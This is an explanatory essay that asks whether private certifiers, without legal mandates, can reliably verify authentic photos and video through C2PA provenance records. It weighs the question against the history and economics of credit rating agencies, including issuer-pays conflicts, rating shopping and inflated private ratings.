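# Whether private certification markets can reliably verify authentic media without mandates

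## What certifying authentic media means, and the claim that demand will supply it

To certify a photograph, video or sound recording is to vouch for it to people who did not witness what it depicts. Editors, courts and insurers have always had to decide which pictures to believe, and people have forged photographs almost since the camera appeared. Generative AI now lets anyone produce a convincing fake in seconds, and detection software makes too many mistakes to settle whether something is genuine. Camera makers, software firms and publishers therefore attach evidence of origin to genuine media so that viewers can recognise it.

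Authentic media are images, video or audio that a device captured from a real scene and that nobody has deceptively altered since. Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what people did to it. The main open standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the BBC, Nikon and Sony. Records that follow the standard are called Content Credentials. The European Union, California and China have begun to require provenance records by law. Opponents of such mandates argue that fraud, embarrassment and lost sales give buyers, publishers and platforms enough reason to pay for proof, and that private certifiers will supply it without a legal requirement. Private certifiers have long worked in other trades, from bonds to kosher food, and their record there can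 help readers judge that claim.

### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a phone that supports Content Credentials. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) describes what such a phone does. Katz runs policy at Encypher, a company that builds provenance tools. The phone first computes a hash of the image, a fixed-length number that a standard formula produces from the file's contents. A typical formula, SHA2-256, produces a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one pixel gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture that matches a given hash.

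Next the phone writes a signed record, or manifest. C2PA (2025) divides it into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. The assertions are statements about the file, such as the time, the device and possibly the place. The standard offers 20 ready-made kinds and requires two of them in every manifest: a list of actions (such as "created" or "edited") and a hash that binds the manifest to this particular picture. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature on the claim makes later changes to it detectable.

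A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits this claim and came from whoever holds the private key. But a public key doesn't identify its owner, so a forger could publish one under a camera maker's name. To guard against this, an organisation called a certificate authority checks who a signer is, a step that an earlier C2PA guide calls "real-world due diligence", and then issues a digital certificate tying the key to the name. The viewer's software holds a trust list, the published list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. Web browsers use the same technique to check whether a bank's site belongs to the bank, though C2PA keeps a separate list and vets applicants through its own programme.

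Because certificates expire, a picture and its record need a time-stamp from a trusted outside service as evidence that they existed while the certificate was valid. A phone with a connection can fetch one immediately, but a camera without a connection has to wait. If nobody adds a time-stamp before the certificate expires, the record eventually stops passing the check.

Back at the desk, the photographer brightens the picture in Adobe Photoshop. The pixels change, so the phone's hash no longer matches. Photoshop writes a second manifest that describes the edit and includes a hash of the phone's manifest, then signs the result with Adobe's key. The original pixels do not usually travel with the edited file, so a later viewer cannot repeat the first check. C2PA says in its current explainer that the viewer relies instead on the editing software's record that the original passed the check when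 it was opened. From the first edit onward, the viewer is trusting Adobe as well as the phone maker. If the photographer had first cropped the picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials, the history would omit the crop, and Adobe would implicitly vouch for the crop by signing the file.

The picture goes to a newspaper and from there to social media. On a site that supports the standard, a reader sees a small "cr" badge and can click it for the history. The badge relies on software that recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate authority. Many other sites remove the manifest during upload, and a screenshot of the picture doesn't include one. An invisible watermark or a stored fingerprint of the image can lead back to a copy of the manifest in online storage, if someone set this up beforehand.

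If the check passes, the reader knows that the holder of a particular key signed the record, that a listed authority tied the key to a named signer, and that the picture and record have not changed since. The check does not show whether the photographer staged the scene or is presenting last year's flood as this morning's. Katz points out that a signing camera pointed at a deepfake on a screen will produce a signed, accurate record that it took the photograph. C2PA concedes that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, that belief in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

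### Device, signer, content

In the example, the signatures were made with the keys of a phone maker and a software firm, and nobody signed in the photographer's name. A certificate on a piece of media can attest to the device or software, to the identity of a person or organisation, or to the content itself. These kinds of certification differ considerably in cost and in how they fail.

Before vouching for a device, a certifier has to establish that the device signs only what its sensor recorded and that nobody can extract its key. One inspection covers every picture a phone model will ever take, so the cost per picture is tiny, but one leaked key casts doubt on all of them. Young and colleagues concluded that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline camera adds the record. They want manufacturers to build secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of hardware,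 into the device.

Verifying identity is a separate task, because someone must check that a key in a newspaper's name belongs to that newspaper. C2PA leaves the identity of people and organisations out of its core specification to protect privacy, but lets extensions add it. Knowing who signed a picture tells the reader whom to hold responsible, though it doesn't prove the picture is genuine. This is most useful when the signer has a reputation to lose, and adds little if the signer is a stranger.

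The only way to verify a picture's content is to examine that particular picture, for example by comparing the street with maps, checking the weather, or telephoning the photographer. News desks and insurance assessors do this, and it takes labour every time. Hardware can do a small part of the work. Sony's cameras, for instance, can embed depth information that shows whether the lens faced a real scene or a flat screen. Readers mostly want to know whether the content is authentic, but the certificates they get are mostly about the device. Readers who treat a certificate about the device as proof of the content will make mistakes even if the cryptography is sound.

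### Accuracy and coverage

A certification system's reliability depends on its accuracy, which is how often its certificates are right, and its coverage, which is how much authentic media carries one. A careful certifier with only a dozen customers could be accurate but would have low coverage.

Both the presence and the absence of a signed record tell a reader more when more authentic pictures carry one, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of 10,000 pictures are authentic, 5% of the authentic ones carry a camera's signed record, and forgers obtain such a record for one fake in 200. Then 250 authentic pictures and 25 fakes carry a record, and a reader who trusts the record is wrong one time in eleven. Of the 9,725 pictures with no record, 4,750 are authentic, or 49%, so the reader learns almost nothing from a missing record. If coverage of authentic pictures rises to 95% and forgers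 succeed at the same rate, a reader who trusts the record is wrong about one time in 190, and only 5% of the pictures without one are authentic.

Present practice is closer to the first case. The C2PA explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and it disavows any two-tier system in which unsigned files count as less trustworthy. Katz, who favours mandates, agrees that a missing manifest proves little in court by itself, because not all cameras create one and platforms routinely strip them. Its absence matters only when the facts of a case suggest that there should be one.

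*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that low coverage is acceptable because provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if it can never label the rest. It recommends that promoters start where authenticity matters most, with official announcements, election information, evidence for courts and payment authorisations. That is a fair answer for someone looking at a signed picture, but it offers little to someone deciding whether to disbelieve an unsigned video of a candidate two days before an election. Young and colleagues also raise the opposite danger, that people will dismiss genuine footage because it has no provenance record.

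### The case for leaving it to demand

Opponents of mandates argue that fakes cost money, and that a large share of the cost falls on firms that can measure it, such as insurers, lenders and payers of warranty claims. On this view, those firms will buy proof of authenticity to reduce their losses, and newsrooms will buy it because a paper that prints a fake loses readers. Photographers will sign their work once signed work sells for more. As signing spreads, unsigned work will start to look suspect, which will push the remaining photographers to sign too. Certification would then spread without a law, which also avoids locking in an unfinished standard.

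Truepic, which sells image authentication and helped to found C2PA, offers the most evidence for the first step. In *Digital Authenticity Can Power Economic Growth*, its chief communications officer, Ibrahim (2025), cites a Deloitte estimate that generative AI could drive US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Ibrahim reports that authenticated photographs cut processing times for car warranty claims by nearly 70% and waiting times for business credentials by nearly 80%, and that they exposed networks of fraudsters who had filed thousands of false claims by reusing pictures of a single "golden part".

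These are a vendor's figures, and Ibrahim does not name the studies behind them. The mechanism is still believable, because a remote photograph replaces an inspector's visit and saves the insurer money even in a year with little fraud. Young and colleagues also list fraud prevention and risk management among the uses of provenance inside organisations. The $40 billion figure is weaker support because doctored photographs are only one part of AI-enabled fraud. Ball (2024), in *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, quotes industry data that put deepfakes at 2.6% of online fraud incidents in 2023, up from 0.2% the year before. Ibrahim argues that demand exists, and also counts legislation among the forces moving authenticity forward.

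Dean Ball, who wrote the Mercatus study, had made the general argument most clearly some months earlier in *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible*, an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The essay predicts that AI-generated content will be trivial to make and will proliferate, so proven camera footage will become the scarcer good, and people will eventually assume that anything nobody can verify as real is AI-generated. Ball expects that converting phones, editing software and social networks to support verification will be hard, but sees a strong social, economic and legal incentive to do it, and suggests that Apple in particular could set a standard that others adopt. The essay concludes that perhaps no government action will be necessary, but that it could "just as easily" turn out that a standard needs a push from policy.

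Ball's Mercatus study does not claim that a market in certificates will be enough on its own. In place of broad watermark and provenance mandates, it proposes laws against people who distribute deepfakes with provable malice, and protection from liability for platforms that take such material down on request within a set time, such as ten business days. It also proposes a mandate for courts and state agencies to run detection tools on documents that people submit under penalty of perjury.

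Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a report from the Center for Data Innovation, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They favor voluntary labels on trustworthy content, reasoning that removing a label from a harmful fake leaves people exposed, whereas removing one from an honest picture does little harm. They also want government agencies to sign their own publications, and public campaigns to teach people what the labels mean. Under these proposals, the government would be an early adopter of the labels and would fund their promotion, which goes beyond leaving the market alone.

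Others rely on a more general distrust of regulation. Novikov, writing against a Danish proposal on deepfakes, borrows an idea from Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984): markets tend to correct harms that regulators miss, but a useful thing wrongly forbidden stays forbidden. The Libertas Institute calls regulation premature because a market in AI detection is growing. The Cato Institute's *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve* observes that society has developed ways to cope with faked images since the nineteenth century. None of these arguments establishes that demand will supply certification. Easterbrook's reasoning applies only if the market does correct the harm, the Libertas Institute cites a market in detectors rather than certificates, and the Cato paper counts both public and private mechanisms among the old remedies.

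Beyond insurers, the whole argument depends on the price premium. Independent economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict one in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They reason that when machines produce nearly everything at nearly no cost, buyers worry about what they cannot check, so any credible signal of origin that makes checking easier will raise the price of the goods that carry it. Evidence of the premium is thin. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) examines the related question of whether buyers pay more for work made by humans. It finds early signs of a separate market, such as Cara, a portfolio site that bars AI-generated submissions, but no proof yet of a lasting difference in price. In a Deloitte survey, 84% of respondents familiar with generative AI agreed that content made with it should always be clearly labelled,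 but this does not show that they would pay for labels.

Where a premium does appear, it may not reach the people who most need it. *Dream machine* (2026) finds that the rewards for verified human work go mostly to famous names and small niche creators, with little for the working professionals in between. *The OnlyFans Economy*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, argues that private systems of authenticity favour those who already own a brand and employ lawyers. A freelance news photographer usually has neither. The essay proposes that the Library of Congress act as a public "digital notary". *Dream machine* also describes a circular problem, in which buyers will pay extra only once the proof is reliable, but the makers of the proof need that extra money to build it.

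### Lemons, and the meaning of silence

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard economic account of markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. His example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to news photographs. If a genuine picture is worth $300 to an editor, a fake is worth nothing, and half of the pictures on offer are fakes that the editor cannot detect, a sensible editor pays no more than $150. Photographers whose genuine pictures cost $200 to take stop offering them, the share of fakes rises, the editor lowers the price again, and the honest trade shrinks further. Kaptur's *Why Authentic Visual Content Isn't Paid More and What Would Change That* describes the picture business in much these terms. The business does not yet have a working equivalent of the organic food label, so buyers cannot tell which pictures are authentic and do not pay more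 for them.

Certificates are the obvious solution to the lemons problem, which therefore supports the case for a market in them. If a $20 certificate brings the price of a photograph back to $300, the photographer will buy it. But this works only if certificates are harder for fakers to get than for honest photographers. If fakers can get them just as easily, they will buy them too, and the editor will again be unable to tell real photographs from fakes, even though each seller has paid $20 for a certificate.

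Catalini and colleagues describe a further difficulty with checking the work of AI agents, and their reasoning also applies to media. A firm that checks its output pays the whole cost, while others share the benefits, which include precedents, tools and general safety. In their model, each firm spends on checking until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of its own losses. A firm that bears only a fraction of the harm its failures cause therefore checks too little, and as that fraction falls towards zero, so does the checking. This creates a lemons market that the participants have no private reason to repair. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and provenance mandates change this, they write, because "they create the economic demand for verification". So the economists who predict the premium also expect the market to fall short without legal intervention. An insurer has reason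 to check photographs because it bears the loss when it pays out on a fake, whereas a platform that carries a fake to millions of voters bears hardly any of the harm.

The best argument for relying on demand is that buyers can infer low quality from a seller's silence, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. Suppose goods range in quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller can either prove the quality or say nothing. Buyers at first value a silent seller's goods at the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by proving it. Only the 1s, 2s and 3s are now unproven, and they average 2, so sellers with a 3 prove theirs too. The average falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 follow, and only those with a 1 stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. It would bring coverage close to complete without any law. Ball's forecast that people will come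 to assume unverified footage is artificial applies the same idea to media.

The result holds only if proof is cheap. If proof costs 1 in the same example, the process stops partway. Sellers with a 5 or a 4 still disclose, but a seller with a 3 would net 2 after paying, the same as by staying silent, so the middle of the market stays silent along with the bottom. Proof must also be credible, since a claim that anyone can make persuades nobody. And it must be available to everyone with something good to show. Viewers cannot distinguish a forger from a witness whose old phone cannot sign images, or from a photographer whose signature a platform has stripped.

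Finally, buyers have to notice when information is withheld and treat that as a bad sign, but in laboratory tests many do not. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or withhold it, and the other player then guessed it. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, largely as the theory predicts for the early rounds of unravelling. But guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, so senders earned more by withholding low numbers. Guessers improved with repeated feedback, which people scrolling past unsigned pictures rarely get.

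Those players also had a financial stake in the truth. Stanford CIS relays the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's argument that many people who share fakes do not care whether the content is real, so long as it fits what they already believe. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* similarly argues that verification achieves little when audiences ignore the markers or distrust the institutions behind them.

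An insurer avoids these problems because, as the paying customer, it can tell claimants which app to use and refuse any claim without signed photographs. Coverage within that channel is therefore complete. Ibrahim's successes all come from channels of this kind. No customer on the open web can impose such a requirement, so good results in warranty claims are weak evidence about news and politics.

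Economics Online's *As AI makes fake news harder to distinguish from factual information* describes a market in which producers pay to have their media certified, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. A certifier that refuses too often then risks losing customers to one that refuses less often.

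## Credit ratings: certifiers paid by the firms they rate

For half a century, credit rating agencies have charged the firms they rate, and economists have studied the results closely. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. On the scale of Standard & Poor's (S&P), AAA is the best grade, BBB− is the lowest that counts as investment grade, and D means default. One step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB−, is a notch. Investors rarely see a borrower's books, just as viewers rarely see the events in a photograph first-hand, so both depend on someone who has. Ratings are easier to check afterwards than photographs, because every bond is eventually either repaid or defaulted on.

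### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that gave letter grades to most listed American railroad bonds. Investors paid for this private certification by buying the book, though no rule required anyone to use the grades. Public information explained most of the grades, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning that investors wanted a higher return for holding it.

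Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One explanation is that photocopiers let subscribers copy the ratings for friends at almost no cost, so fewer investors had a reason to pay. A good rating helps an issuer only if investors know about it, so issuers will pay for ratings and welcome the copying. Another explanation is that the collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened lenders and made issuers more eager to show that they were sound. Media certifiers face a worse copying problem, because a verdict that a photograph is authentic fits in one sentence, and a reader who has paid for it can pass it on to everyone else. A certifier that wants its verdicts to circulate will tend to charge the photographer, the publisher or the camera maker.

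For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, before and after S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch; afterwards they rose and the difference disappeared. A healthier economy can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too. The increase was also limited to bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality, and a general change in S&P's methods would probably not have affected only those bonds.

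The customer's identity clearly affected S&P's ratings, though the comparison doesn't show which set of ratings was right. S&P may have been too severe when it worked for investors, who complain more about defaults than about missed opportunities.

### When inflating a rating pays

An agency that finds a weak bond can report what it found and lose the fee, or award a good grade and collect it. If it cares only about money, it inflates when

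fee > (chance that someone catches it) × (value of the reputation it would lose).

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) built a model of the market around this condition. An issuer brings an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability p. The agency studies the investment and receives a signal of its quality that is correct with probability e > ½. The issuer pays the agency a pre-announced fee, φ, only if it chooses to have the rating published. If the agency ignores a bad signal and the investment then defaults, the agency loses its reputation, worth ρ in future profits. A share α of investors are trusting and take ratings at face value, while the others work out the agency's incentives.

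After a bad signal, the investment really is bad with probability e, so it defaults with probability ep. The agency therefore inflates when

φ > epρ.

Suppose the signal is right nine times in ten, one bad investment in five defaults, and the agency's reputation is worth $5 million. The agency's expected loss from inflating a rating is 0.9 × 0.2 × $5 million, or $900,000, so a $600,000 fee is too small to make inflating worthwhile. Now suppose business is booming and only one bad investment in ten defaults. The expected loss falls to $450,000, and the same fee makes inflating profitable.

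Investors who realise that an agency passes everything will pay nothing extra for its good grade, so the issuer can profit from an inflated rating only if some investors are trusting. As α rises, the issuer gains more from the grade and the agency can charge more for it, until φ exceeds epρ. In a 2009 draft, Bolton and colleagues reasoned that agencies are most likely to mislead investors during booms, because more investors are then trusting and an agency runs less risk of exposure.

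Adding a second agency can make ratings less reliable, because issuers are the customers and agencies compete to give them what they want. An issuer that gets a bad report from one agency can seek a second, publish the good report and withhold the bad one, and trusting investors will not ask about the missing opinion. A rival also takes some of the future business that makes a reputation valuable, which lowers ρ. Competition could help if investors moved from lax agencies to stricter ones, but investors would have to notice the difference and issuers would have to want strict ratings.

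In media certification, φ is what a publisher or manufacturer pays, p is the chance that a certified fake is discovered, and α is the share of viewers who see a badge and look no further. p is probably low, because a staged photograph can circulate for years without anyone proving it false, whereas a missed bond payment becomes public within days. α is probably high, because a viewer scrolling through a feed puts far less effort into checking a picture than a pension fund puts into checking a bond. The main protection is a large ρ, which only a well-known certifier has.

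### Shopping among honest raters

Rating shopping can make ratings too high even when every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, as saying that "the banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating", and that a bank that disagreed with Moody's could take the deal to a competitor. In the paper's model, every agency makes an honest estimate that is right on average, but the issuer collects several estimates and publishes the most favourable, so the ratings investors see are too high.

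Suppose that two agencies rate a bond, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The higher of the two ratings exceeds their average by half the gap between them. That gap averages 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, so the higher rating is on average 0.56σ too generous. The highest of three ratings is on average 0.85σ too generous, and the highest of five 1.16σ. An issuer can therefore get a more flattering rating by asking more agencies, even if no agency becomes less honest.

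How much this matters depends on σ, which is larger for more complex securities. For a simple bond, agencies might disagree by a quarter of a notch. The best of three opinions is then about a fifth of a notch too high, which is scarcely worth a second fee. For a complicated security on which σ is two notches, the best of three is 1.7 notches too high, enough to make a BBB bond look almost like an A−. Skreta and Veldkamp use this difference to explain why, if payment by issuers corrupts ratings, the damage appeared so late. Issuers had been paying since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. They argue that issuers had little reason to shop for ratings until securities became complex enough for raters to disagree.

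An investor who knew how many ratings an issuer had bought could correct for the bias. Issuers have no reason to share that number, so one remedy would be to make them disclose every rating they request. Another would be to have investors commission the ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp find that this reduces the bias but could make the market for information collapse, because investors could again photocopy ratings instead of paying for them.

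There is almost no room to shop for a favorable certifier when the question is whether a given key signed a given file, because every competent certifier will reach the same answer. There is more room when certifiers must judge whether an edit was deceptive or a scene was staged, since honest certifiers will differ. Pass-or-fail certificates make shopping more dangerous. If each certifier wrongly passes 5% of fakes and their mistakes are independent, a forger who can try five of them will obtain a certificate 23% of the time, and the public won't see the refusals.

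### Evidence from corporate bonds and mortgage securities

Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating for most of the twentieth century, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, treated Fitch's growth as a natural experiment. They found that as Fitch gained business, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less correlated with the yields investors demanded and worse at predicting default. If ratings had risen only because borrowers had become safer, they should have predicted default as well as before.

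However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that already differed in some way that also affected their ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated the test with controls for such unobserved differences and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Whether competition harmed ordinary corporate ratings is therefore in dispute.

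The evidence is stronger for the mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008, many of which were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools bonds or loans and divides the income from them into layers, or tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out all those beneath it. The rating agency decides how large the AAA tranche can be, and the bank earns more if it is larger, because investors accept the lowest interest on that tranche.

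Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA tranche that a leading agency's own model allowed with the one the agency approved for 916 CDOs. The agency frequently approved a larger tranche than the model allowed, and the excess grew over time. The usual features of a deal did not explain these adjustments well, as they might have if analysts had honest reasons to overrule the model, such as knowing something about a deal that it left out. The largest adjustments went to CDOs for which the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

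In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone and report that agencies cut 500 tranches by more than ten notches. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis were of securities rated AAA. In the published version of the study, they put the write-downs of banks, insurers and asset managers at about $520 billion.

Even an agency with no conflict of interest would have made large mistakes, because house prices fell across the United States at once and hardly anyone's model had allowed for that. The mass of downgrades therefore does not by itself prove a conflict. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping and found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. One would expect this if some issuers had published the only good opinion they could get,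 although Benmelech and Dlugosz call the evidence only suggestive. Griffin and Tang compared the agency's decisions with its own model, so their results are harder to explain as an honest mistake.

### What the ratings still got right

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the issuer-pays model. It argues that the model gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government ratings would. Its main evidence is that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years, and that this was true even of mortgage securities and CDOs during the crisis.

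This is a real achievement, but it concerns the order of the grades and not their level. If an agency raised every rating by three notches, an investor comparing two bonds would lose little, because the safer one would still have the higher grade, but an investor who relied on AAA to mean almost no risk could lose a great deal. A certificate of authenticity usually has only one grade, so readers have no ranking to use if the certifier lowers its standard.

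The defence is stronger for ordinary corporate bonds. These bonds are relatively simple, many investors follow the companies, and no single issuer provides much of an agency's income, so an agency risks more by inflating a rating than it could earn from one client. Mortgage securities, by contrast, were arranged by a small number of banks that brought repeated deals, and any of them could threaten to take a large account elsewhere. In a market for media certificates, a phone maker or large platform would have bargaining power like that of the banks, while an independent photographer would have as little as an ordinary corporate borrower.

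A defender of private certification can also object that bond ratings were never a free market. American bank regulators restricted banks to investment-grade bonds in the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began designating the agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. The law professor Partnoy (1999) argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* that the agencies had come to prosper more by selling access to the advantages such rules give highly rated bonds than by selling information. Bernstein and colleagues point out that ratings could move bond prices through these rules even if they contained no information, so they went back to 1909, before such rules existed, to test whether investors valued the ratings themselves.

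Without rules, however, the market might not produce ratings for every bond. In Veldkamp and Kurlat's (2016) analysis, the outcome depends on the number of investors. If only a few investors share an asset, each carries a lot of its risk and will pay noticeably more for it once a rating reduces the uncertainty, so the issuer has good reason to buy a rating. The market also produces information on its own when there are very many investors, but it may not when the number is in between. Moody's early success with railroad bonds therefore does not prove that demand will produce certificates everywhere.

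### Rules that create demand for a grade

A rule that rewards a good rating makes some buyers want the rating for its own sake. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) models how this affects an agency that has to spend money to find out how risky a bond is.

A rule that rewards top grades can make inflating them more profitable than investigating, as a hypothetical example shows. An agency rates 100 bonds, of which 40 are good, and can investigate each for 50 cents. Investors will pay $3 more for a top-graded bond if they believe the agency has investigated. They will pay another $2, even if the grade is uninformative, because a rule lets them hold less capital against top-graded bonds. Suppose the agency can collect these gains as fees. If it investigates and gives only the good bonds the top grade, it collects 40 × $5 = $200 and keeps $150 after costs. If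 it gives all 100 bonds the top grade without investigating, investors stop believing it and pay only the extra $2, but every issuer will now pay for the grade, so the agency keeps 100 × $2 = $200. If the rule made the grade worth only 50 cents, the agency would earn $90 by investigating and $50 by inflating grades.

Loss of reputation hardly protects anyone when ratings are inflated, because investors know the ratings are uninformative and buy the securities anyway. According to Opp and colleagues, rules that favour highly rated securities can make ratings either more or less informative, but they always increase the volume of securities with high ratings. When the rules favour these securities strongly enough, the agency stops investigating and sells high ratings that let its customers get round the rules.

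A recent change in American insurance rules provides a test. A life insurer must hold capital against possible losses on its bonds, and the amount depends on their ratings. Until 2021, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their rules, sorted bonds into six categories, and AAA and A− bonds both required capital equal to 0.39% of their value. The new schedule has 20 categories and requires 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−, so a difference of a few notches now substantially changes how much capital an insurer must hold. Meanwhile, insurers had begun to buy more bonds with private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays. The rules treat these ratings like public ones. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, puts insurers' holdings of privately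 rated bonds at $478 billion in 2025, about ten times the figure a few years earlier.

*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. Bonds with private ratings carried a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower than similar bonds with public ratings. They also yielded almost a full percentage point more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, so investors considered them riskier than the grade implied. Insurers that the new schedule hit harder bought more of these privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. The reform appeared to have made these insurers' portfolios safer, but correcting for inflated ratings removed about half of the improvement.

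Drexler and Polacek found that, among investment-grade bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, those with private ratings defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for those with public ratings. After controlling for other differences, they estimate that private ratings were inflated by about one notch overall and three notches for investment-grade bonds. Publicly rated bonds defaulted more often at lower grades, but private ratings were little help in predicting which bonds would default. Yet when Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same market yield, the extra defaults among those with private ratings almost disappeared. Buyers had recognized that the grades were inflated and demanded higher yields to compensate. They wanted the grades to satisfy the regulator, as in the model of Opp and colleagues.

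A Columbia Business School study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi gives a similar estimate. Assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as assets with the same public grade, a difference of two to three notches, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS called the conclusions "severely flawed". Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), writing for Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), object that the study counts accounting write-downs instead of defaults, treats a one-dollar write-down like one of several million, and infers the gap in notches without observing it. They add that the strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of the holdings, and that the extra capital the study calls for, about $4 billion, is roughly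 0.5% of what the industry has.

Some of KBRA's objections are sound, even though it is one of the three firms that issue most of these ratings. Drexler and Polacek avoid the main objection by counting bonds that fell into the lowest regulatory category, which covers default and severe distress. They also find the gap among the safer grades, where KBRA considers the evidence weakest. Their sample includes only 64 defaults on privately rated bonds, so "three notches" is a rough figure, but all three studies agree on the direction of the gap.

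The NAIC had reached a similar figure earlier. Its staff compared their own ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received, and found the private ratings were three notches higher on average. According to a press report reproduced in a document from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, small agencies rated about three notches above the staff and large ones about two. The NAIC withdrew the report after the industry objected. The sample probably overstates the typical gap, since insurers have the most reason to seek another rating when the first one disappoints. But seeking another rating for that reason is rating shopping, and insurers who do it go to the smaller agencies. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), from the Structured Finance Association, cites an SEC estimate that small and mid-sized agencies issue more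 than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

Drexler and Polacek say that investors pay for private letter ratings, so the issuer-pays model does not explain the inflation in them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found something similar at Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency that tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who had to satisfy capital rules wanted those bonds to have better grades. In the early 1970s, by contrast, S&P's subscribers mostly wanted to avoid losses, and its ratings were stricter. A certifier's strictness depends on whether the paying customer loses money when the certificate is wrong. An insurer that pays claims on signed photographs loses money on false certificates, so it will want a strict certifier. A platform that needs a certificate only to comply with a law will prefer a cheap, lenient certifier, unless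 the law also penalises false certificates. Another possible remedy is to have someone other than the certified firm choose and pay the certifier, as researchers arranged for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Regulators have struggled to stop relying on ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and made rating agencies more accountable. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), Partnoy argues that these reforms failed because regulators thwarted them. State insurance rules, which the act did not cover, continued to use ratings, and the NAIC has tried to supervise the raters more closely instead. Insurers have had to file a report explaining each private rating since 2022, and bonds without a report have received a punitive capital charge since 2024.

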